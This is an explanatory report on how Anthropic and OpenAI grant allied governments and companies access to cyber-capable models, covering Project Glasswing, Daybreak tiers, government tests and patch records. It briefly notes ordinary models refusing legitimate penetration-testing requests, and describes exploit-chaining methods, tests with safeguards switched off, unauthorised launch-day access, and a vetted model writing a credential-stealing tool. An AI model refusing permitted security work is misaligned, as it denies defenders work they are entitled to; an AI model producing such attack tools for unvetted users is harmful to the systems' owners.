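# How AI developers decide whether to give allied foreign governments access to cyber-capable models

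## Cyber-capable models and the kinds of access a government can be given

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. By the spring of 2026 the strongest general-purpose language models could do this, and their developers restricted access to the most capable versions. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. A few weeks later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched Daybreak to give vetted defenders access to its own cyber models. Governments allied with the United States therefore depended on private companies in another country for access to tools that could find security flaws in their ministries, hospitals and power grids.

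A vulnerability is a software flaw that somebody could abuse, and an exploit is code that abuses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. An N-day is a vulnerability that is public and has a fix that many machines still lack.

### From reading code to a working attack

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to look for security holes. The researchers placed a program and its source code in a sealed container with no internet connection and gave the model a short prompt that essentially asked it to find a security hole. The model first rated every source file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet gets a 5. Separate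 copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest rated. Each copy read the code, guessed where it might break, ran the program to check the guess, and repeated this until it gave up or produced a bug report with a demonstration attack. A final copy read the reports and threw out the trivial ones.

Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, and turned it into an exploit with no human help after the first request. FreeBSD's network file-sharing code copied data from incoming messages into a 128-byte space in memory. Only 96 of those bytes were free, but the code checked only that the data stayed under 400 bytes, so an attacker could write up to 304 bytes past the end and control what the machine did next. The exploit gives a stranger on the internet full control of the server. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes and each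 message had room for only 200, so the model split it across six messages.

Taking control of well-defended software usually requires more than one flaw. The core of the Linux operating system randomizes its memory layout, so an attacker who can write to memory doesn't know where to write. A second flaw that lets the attacker read memory reveals the layout. Carlini and colleagues count nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two to four Linux flaws this way to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. It never managed to break into Linux over a network, even after several thousand scans.

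A defender then fixes the flaw. The model can draft a patch, and the defender can test it by running the exploit against the patched program. If the exploit still works, the patch has failed.

Attackers and defenders do the same work up to that last step, so the same ability serves both, which is what "dual use" means here. It is hard to leave out the ability to attack, partly because Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also make it better at patching. Defenders also need exploits. Reading the FreeBSD code suggested that a standard protection would stop the attack, and the researchers learned that the protection did not apply there only when they built the exploit.

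A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and Mythos Preview can quickly turn that information into an attack. Given 100 known Linux flaws, it selected 40 as promising and wrote working attacks for more than half of those. One of the harder attacks took under a day and cost under $2,000. Repair is much slower. When Anthropic announced the model, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could gain in the short run if developers release such models carelessly. On that reasoning, early access gives a government a head start of some months, and a government without it learns about its own vulnerabilities later than the organisations that have it.

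### What the tests found

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names exploit-writing as one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, a test built on 41 patched flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 21 cases. No other model did so in any case under the same conditions.

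Governments ran their own tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models on simulated company networks that it calls cyber ranges. Its April range, "The Last Ones", is a small, weakly defended network. A full takeover takes 32 steps, starting with initial reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

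Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI's conclusion about finding flaws was less firm. At 21 large organisations, the count of serious recorded flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and a surge in spending on older models might have turned up many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software for moving data, had already run several AI scanners over their code. Mythos Preview found one minor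 flaw in the code and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

This was fairly good news for a government without Mythos. It could still search its own code with generally available models, as Carlini and colleagues advised defenders to do. But it lacked a fast way to prove which flaws an attacker could exploit.

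By December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder range, one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, with one more run lost to an infrastructure fault, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

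Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. The models started on a connected machine with no login details, and their goal was administrator control of the research network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

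Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no human or AI team was watching. One Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines. However, AISI did not try larger budgets or have a human steer the model, and it regards the result as a lower bound.

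The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review the range's design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

### What "access" can mean

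AISI could run these tests only because OpenAI and Anthropic let it. The access it had is one of several quite different kinds that a government may mean when it asks for "access".

Governments can be given access for evaluation or for operational use. Evaluation access lets a government body test a model's abilities and risks. AISI often gets it before a model's launch, under voluntary agreements, and developers benefit from the testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the institute's American counterpart, found two previously unknown flaws in the company's ChatGPT Agent product and used them to build an attack that worked about half the time. Operational access lets an agency use the model in its own work, such as finding flaws in its systems. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes trials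 of operational access led by a joint centre of the NCSC and the science department.

Evaluation and defensive use can be hard to separate. AISI engineers used several leading models to test the institute's own research platform, and one model, at a cost of under £150, found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. This was defensive work on a live system, done by a testing body, so an agreement "for evaluation only" would have to specify whether it allows such work.

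The purpose of access also affects what the developer learns. A tester's requests mostly concern made-up networks, while an agency's requests would leave a record of its own unrepaired vulnerabilities in a foreign company's logs. If the developer cuts off a tester, it loses a free inspection of its model, but cutting off an agency could interrupt a search for flaws before it is finished.

How much the developer can see depends on where the model runs. Under hosted access, the model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers. Every request passes through them, so the developer can log it, block it or close the account. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's safety document for Mythos Preview, describes automated detectors that monitor the model's use for categories of misuse. If the developer instead hands over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained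 model, anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer, who sees only what they choose to report. A contract can require the copy's return, but the developer has no technical way to enforce it. The developer's staff could also maintain a sealed installation on government machines, which would leave the company some control and keep the requests private.

Some developers, mostly Chinese, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A government that cannot get hosted access can fall back on these models, though they lag behind closed ones. AISI found in mid-2026 that, on cyber tasks, leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. NIST, the US standards institute, reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts; the best publicly released closed models finished it in 6 or 7. Haigh expects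 open models to reach the level of the Astra models during 2027.

Developers can set a model's safeguards separately from the form of access they provide. The ordinary version of a model may refuse a penetration tester's legitimate request because it looks just like an attacker's, so developers offer vetted users versions that refuse less. According to CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*, OpenAI pairs its most permissive version with stronger identity checks and closer oversight of accounts. The developer therefore knows more about these users than about its other customers. It can also restore the safeguards as a milder sanction than ending a government's access.

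The value of access also depends on which model the ally gets. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, one generation later, always did. Abilities can also differ widely between builds of the same model. AISI later tested a newer build of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. An agreement that names a model but doesn't cover updates could leave an ally well behind within months. With hosted access, the developer also controls which version the ally uses, since it can change or retire the version on its servers.

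Finally, a government can receive the findings without the model. Anthropic already works this way with software makers. Human experts check the most serious flaws, then Anthropic reports them privately to the maintainers and publishes the details later. Everyone who runs the repaired software benefits, including allied governments. But the developer chooses where to look, and it is unlikely to examine software that a ministry wrote for its own use, such as a tax system. The developer can withhold a finding but can't recall one it has sent, and attackers who obtained a list of unrepaired flaws could exploit them without access to the model.

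### Whose permission an ally needs

The leading developers of closed models are American, so an ally's request goes to a US company and often also to the US government. Besides the two British bodies, the usual allied applicants are ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks. On the US side, the National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects the most sensitive American networks, so it has an interest in both the offensive and defensive uses of these models. The Commerce Department licenses exports and includes CAISI. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is the White House office for cybersecurity policy.

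American officials had no automatic right to these models either. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that in April 2026 the White House was still discussing terms on which federal agencies might use Mythos Preview. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses, and the two were in court. At that stage, Anthropic was deciding whether its own government got access. Two months later, a US export order directly involved Washington in deciding which foreigners could have access.

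## Anthropic's Project Glasswing and its list of partners

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic had spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage internal systems, which it had never done with an earlier model. Staff then found that the model could discover and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic wrote in its safety document for the model that it decided to give Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for cyber defence because of those findings.

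No rule required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview or dictated whom it chose as users. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, covers dangers such as help with biological weapons and models that sabotage the people running them. Anthropic judged those risks low for Mythos Preview and noted in the same document that the policy did not require it to withhold the model.

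### What Anthropic asked of partners

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the reasoning. The company expected that other developers would soon have models with the same abilities and that some might release them carelessly, so it wanted the makers of the most important software to fix its flaws first. Anthropic would not make such models generally available until it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, which it planned to test on a weaker Claude Opus model.

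Project Glasswing partners had to build or maintain critical software, use the model for defence and share what they learned "to the extent they're able". Anthropic named twelve launch partners: itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations without naming them. Early press reports put the total at about 40, and Anthropic later said it was roughly 50.

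Members could scan their own code and open-source code, test programs for which they had no source code, and run mock attacks on their own systems. They had hosted access to the model, through Anthropic's service or the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Once the free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

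Choosing partners this way makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible while giving few organisations access. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every ministry that installs the update is safer. But this approach favours organisations that make software over those that run it, and most governments mainly run it. On the launch page, Anthropic offered open-source maintainers a way to apply and said it was ready to work with American local, state and federal representatives, but it offered foreign governments no way to apply.

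Anthropic had also written confidentiality protections into the agreements, because partners feared that attackers would target them if their findings got out. By May it had loosened them, according to a Reuters report by Babu. Partners could now share findings with other companies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers or the press, as long as they followed the usual norms for responsible disclosure. Before that, a government outside the programme probably had to wait for the public fix.

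### The public bodies that got in early

Until shortly before June, Britain's AISI was the only group outside the United States known to have access to Mythos, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. It was one of several outside groups, some of them government bodies, that Anthropic gave the model to so they could assess its risks in cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of human control. AISI had tracked AI hacking ability since 2023, and few other allied governments had an institute that could have done the same testing.

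Britain may have got more than test results from this arrangement. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to the model through AISI. Access arranged for evaluation had apparently reached agencies that do operational work, though Axios didn't report what they did with the model.

Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government on the model's full offensive and defensive abilities before any outside release, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). The briefings included CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps American banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves.

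A briefing did not guarantee access. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that two weeks after the launch CISA still lacked the model, while the NSA was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce under the Trump administration, but it was unclear whether this had slowed it down. It got access only in mid-June, according to Defense One (2026). By then Canada's cyber security centre already had the model. Early access therefore didn't simply go to Americans first, or to defensive agencies first within the American government.

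### The NSA, and use beyond defence

The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which was then trying to cut Anthropic off. The Pentagon had demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic had refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually keeps for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic went to court.

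Despite this, the NSA was using Mythos Preview, and one of Axios's two sources said that other parts of the department were too. In May, according to Babu, the Pentagon's top technology official said the department was deploying the model to find and patch flaws across the US government, even as it hurried to stop using Anthropic's products.

In early June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA's interest went beyond patching. According to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026), which relays the report, Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to help it use the model for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set the model up.

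Accounts of the same report differ on whether the NSA was already using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says it was. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the NSA first used the model on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's, and had now begun to explore offensive use. TechRepublic's more cautious account is probably safer to rely on.

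Either way, the newspaper's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's terms. The safety document states that partners receive the model "for defensive cybersecurity purposes only". If the newspaper was right, the NSA had different terms or had gone beyond the published ones.

Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, said in Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) that a flaw the United States exploits in an adversary's network may also exist in American infrastructure, so the government has to defend against the same flaws it exploits. Allied governments run much of the same software but have no vote on whether Washington reports a flaw or keeps it secret.

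### The White House objects

In late April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have raised the total from roughly 50 to 120. The White House told Anthropic that it disagreed. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, attributes the opposition to concerns about misuse and computing capacity. The concern about misuse was greater because a group of unauthorised users had gained access to the model on launch day.

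Each request to a hosted model takes up time on specialised chips, and a developer has a limited number of them. Officials, including the president's AI adviser David Sacks, believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors and that its new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to help, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. They feared that more users would limit the government's own access. An Anthropic spokesperson disagreed, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement carried by Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

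The press reports give no figures for either claim, so it is hard to say who was right. Anthropic was considering raising money at a valuation above $900 billion, partly to secure the infrastructure to run Mythos at scale, which suggests that capacity was at least a future problem.

The capacity argument is harder for allies to overcome than the security argument. A foreign agency can address concerns about misuse by accepting stricter vetting or closer monitoring, but it can do nothing about scarcity, because even a trustworthy user takes chip time away from somebody else. The White House had its own interest in the limited capacity. Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* reported that in the same week the White House was drafting guidance that would let more federal agencies use Mythos despite the supply-chain label.

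The reports mention no legal order. An official's objection seems to have been enough to pause the expansion, or at least Anthropic announced no further expansion for about five weeks. In its May update on the programme, the company said it would work with "US and allied governments" to add partners.

### The June expansion

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, more than twice the number the White House had resisted. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) credits several weeks of close collaboration with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It does not explain how the April objections were resolved.

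Anthropic now gave slightly fuller criteria. Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the company did not list, before getting access. Partners also had to have code that could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many members were vendors whose code other organisations rely on.

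The 100-million figure suits Samsung or the payments network Swift but is a poor fit for governments. Canada has about 40 million people and New Zealand about five million, so their national systems could hardly reach it on their own. Anthropic applied the figure only to "most" partners, so it must have admitted the rest on some other ground.

The Financial Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, listed fourteen new countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. Adding the United States and Britain makes sixteen, consistent with Anthropic's figure of "more than 15". Switzerland and India are not treaty allies of the United States, and the list includes no country from the eastern half of the European Union.

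A country may be on this list only because a member company is based there, so the list doesn't show which governments are members. For instance, Swift and the securities depository Euroclear, both of which the newspaper names as new members, are based in Belgium. Anthropic declined to identify the new participants, so everything known about government participation comes from ministers and unnamed sources.

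Canada is the clearest case. Global News reported that AI minister Evan Solomon met Anthropic in April, before Canada joined, and called its approach of working with defenders first "the responsible path". It also reported that Solomon confirmed to reporters on 2 June that the government had joined. Canada's access runs through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which is part of the Communications Security Establishment, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model*. The Establishment is Canada's signals intelligence agency, so, as in Washington, the same employer is responsible for both cyber defence and eavesdropping.

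Japan's participation is also documented, and it shows how involved the US government was in the decision. Japan's finance minister announced that the Japanese government and some Japanese financial institutions were among the participants, as had "been agreed for some time" with the US Treasury. According to the transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Japan at a meeting in mid-May, three weeks earlier, that this would happen in about two weeks. The minister considered the promise largely kept.

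Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* reports that the Japanese government classes 15 industries as critical, including electricity and water, but has not disclosed whether any company outside finance has Mythos. The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, welcomed the wider access for "like-minded nations".

Less is public about the other countries. The Financial Times named Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom in South Korea, all of them companies. The Australian outlet Capital Brief relied on the Financial Times for Australia's inclusion and named no Australian agency. India, New Zealand and the European countries are listed without further detail. The Financial Times also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that NATO and ENISA had been admitted.

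These governments joined the programme for Mythos Preview. Ten days later a US export order stopped foreign nationals from using its successor, Mythos 5.

### Did the head start work?

Anthropic argued that a short list would give the makers of important software time to repair it. In June it predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It also wrote that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

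There is good evidence that Mythos Preview helps companies with their own engineers find software flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026), which puts the partners' combined total at more than 10,000 serious flaws.

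Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software in use. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Security firms and Anthropic's staff then checked 1,752 of the serious ones by hand. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

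Anthropic explained that many reports were recent and that it was probably missing some fixes, but the number of fixes was still low in September. Garrity (2026), writing for the security firm VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger. Of 26,153 findings, 2,096 had gone to a maintainer without a confirmed fix, and 202 had been fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, which is still under 2% of the findings.

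That percentage makes things look worse than they are, since the total includes minor flaws and false alarms, and the ledger leaves out what partners fixed in their own products. But the ledger has other problems. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Security expert Bruce Schneier was blunter about the May figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he wrote that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was "a big problem".

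A longer list of partners would not obviously have helped, because the delay is in checking reports and repairing flaws. More users with Mythos would have sent more reports to the same tired volunteers. Allied governments could have supplied people to check the reports without having access to the model.

The other half of the argument, that attackers would not have access to a comparable model, is harder to test. By June the Financial Times was already describing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had given to a larger group of trusted partners, as similar in ability. If rival developers also vet their users, defenders keep their head start until anyone can download a comparable model. AISI estimates that downloadable models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which would end the head start between August and November. In September, most of the open-source findings had still not reached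 a maintainer.

Some critics thought Anthropic had less to withhold than it claimed. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had presented as a discovery, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. But detecting a flaw that someone has already found is easier than searching for it, and the model's clearest lead was in writing exploits. If that is right, the short list of partners kept the more dangerous ability from attackers, and excluded defenders lost somewhat less than they feared.

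### The states left off

Excluded governments run the same operating systems, browsers and network equipment as the members, so they also benefit from the fixes. They still have to check their own software and network settings without the model.

Anthropic narrowed this gap in August by letting Enterprise customers have Mythos 5 scan code they own, through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes but do not instruct the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, where a user can steer the model towards an attack. A ministry could in principle have its tax system checked this way without joining Glasswing, but it would have to show its code to an American company and would not get the exploits that prove which flaws matter.

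The complaint about who decides is harder to answer. The Next Web wrote that a private company had decided on its own where the access list ends. That was roughly true for the first three weeks. After the White House's objection and Bessent's promise to Japan, it looks more as if Anthropic chose and Washington could delay or encourage. This is arguably worse for an excluded ally, which has to persuade both when neither has published its criteria for access.

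The Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, makes the same objection in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. It accepts that there are reasonable arguments for graded access, but asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse anyone has who is denied access. It contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which sets out when the European Commission's AI Office may demand access to evaluate a model. It also warns that a government can more easily pressure a company that negotiates alone, without a common industry standard. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court when the White House objected, so it had more reason than most to give way.

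The EU comparison is limited because a legal right to evaluate would not have given Canada or Japan a tool to defend their networks. Published criteria and a way to appeal would still have helped them. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the right one to do this work. In October, it replaced the single list with three tiers, which it still sets itself. Security teams can apply for the tiers, and Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into one called Specialized Access.

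## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI lets any defender apply and then checks who is applying, whereas Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing itself. OpenAI started with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest model at the time, to refuse clearly malicious requests, and had added automated filters for suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that such restrictions also hindered legitimate security work. Under the Trusted Access pilot, people who verified their identity ran into fewer blocks, and a small number of security teams could ask to join an invite-only group with more permissive models. OpenAI expected other developers to release many cyber-capable models soon, some with downloadable weights, and wanted defenders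 to have its models first.

### Governments apply

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refuses fewer security requests. It can also reverse-engineer compiled software, which lets defenders look for flaws in a program without the source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that Trusted Access for Cyber would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but the new model went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

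The first participants were much like Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies, most of them banks and security firms, and five were also Glasswing launch partners. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and the UK AISI for evaluation.

The following week OpenAI demonstrated the model in Washington to about 50 federal cyber defenders. It also began briefing the United States' Five Eyes intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to get them vetted and signed up, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. A source told Axios that government applicants were going through the same vetting as commercial customers. The briefings had only just started, so the Axios article doesn't cover which of the four signed up.

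On 30 April OpenAI published an action plan that promised access to governments "at every level". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* notes that the plan mentioned the "US and its allies" but did not specify which governments would get access.

In May OpenAI put Trusted Access for Cyber and its code-security tools under one name, Daybreak. On 10 August it split Daybreak's access into two tiers, Blue and Red. By 3 September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, including defence and law enforcement organisations, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That was about ten times Glasswing's membership after its June expansion. OpenAI gave no breakdown by country.

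### How an applicant gets approved

The route for individuals is the best documented. According to OpenAI's help pages, an applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan and register at least two secure ways of signing in, one of them a physical security key. The account then stops accepting passwords and emailed codes. Next, the applicant goes through an identity check. OpenAI may still reject someone who completes every step.

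For a company, an administrator submits the application, and OpenAI may verify the organisation instead of checking each employee. OpenAI can ask about the applicant's security skills, planned work and the accounts it will use. It weighs factors including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor requires OpenAI to judge how useful an applicant is, so it still does some of the choosing it wanted to avoid.

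Approved users accept a Cyber Abuse Policy. They may work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or share it with outsiders. The looser safeguards do not apply by default. An administrator enables them for particular staff or projects, and the user must then turn them on for the request.

OpenAI controls use after approval partly through monitoring, and it watches Red customers most closely. In April it warned that customers who wanted it to keep no record of their requests might face limits on the most permissive models, because it would not be able to see what they were doing. But the November rules for GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialised model, let customers with "zero data retention" use the model after setting up Private Safety Processing, presumably a way to run misuse checks without keeping the requests. A state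 agency would care more than most customers about whether OpenAI keeps its requests, given what they reveal.

OpenAI can also withdraw access. In August it removed an unspecified number of individual Blue accounts after correcting a fault in its verification process. On its troubleshooting page, OpenAI called this "our error" and invited the affected users to reapply, without promising approval. It also said that verification allowed no retries or appeals, and that support staff could not override or explain a result. The Royal United Services Institute's complaint about Anthropic, that a rejected applicant has no recourse, therefore also applied to OpenAI's identity checks.

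### What each tier allows

The tiers relax OpenAI's filters and the model's own trained refusals separately. Blue mostly loosens the filters, while Red adds specialised models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less often.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the three levels of access differ, using a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asks for a demonstration attack, ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a safe alternative, such as a scanner that detects vulnerable versions. The version for verified defenders writes the attack and the instructions for running it. When asked to try the attack on a live website, that version also refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool to do it. Nothing in the request shows that the user has permission to attack the site. OpenAI relies instead on its earlier checks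 and the user's promise.

By late November the tiers worked as follows, according to OpenAI's help page:

| Tier | Who can get it | General models that refuse less | Specialised cyber models | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | None | None | Code review, patching |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Models up to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | None | Malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes |
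| Daybreak Red | Organisations with a separate approval | Newer models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval | Penetration testing, writing exploits |

Red access allows far more offensive work than Blue. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports OpenAI's August measurements of how often its models would go along with advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model that OpenAI had released in stages, completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new Red model, completed 95.0%. An announcement that a government "has Daybreak" therefore means little unless one knows which tier it has.

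That test measured willingness more than skill. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, an exploit-writing test, under the standard step limit. OpenAI also did not train GPT-5.5-Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-5.6-Cyber, to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. Up to the summer, then, approval for the top tier mainly gave users a more willing model, not a more skilled one.

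GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, is also much more capable. It wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). On a test of remote attacks, it completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused them all.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. This is one level above its rating for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the higher rating, OpenAI also requires Red customers to get a second approval and have a verified security setup, and API requests must come from approved IP addresses.

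OpenAI has also widened what Red permits. In May, it said its safeguards would keep blocking credential theft. In August, it showed GPT-5.6-Cyber agreeing to write a tool that bypasses the password store on Apple computers and decrypts the browser's cookies, the files that keep a user logged in to websites. GPT-5.5-Cyber had refused the same request. Such a tool could be useful to both penetration testers and thieves.

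### What OpenAI asks of a foreign state

The documented steps include no check that applies only to foreign state agencies. During November, OpenAI added a separate application form for governments to the help page, so it may now ask them different questions than it asks companies. The page lists the same review factors for all applicants.

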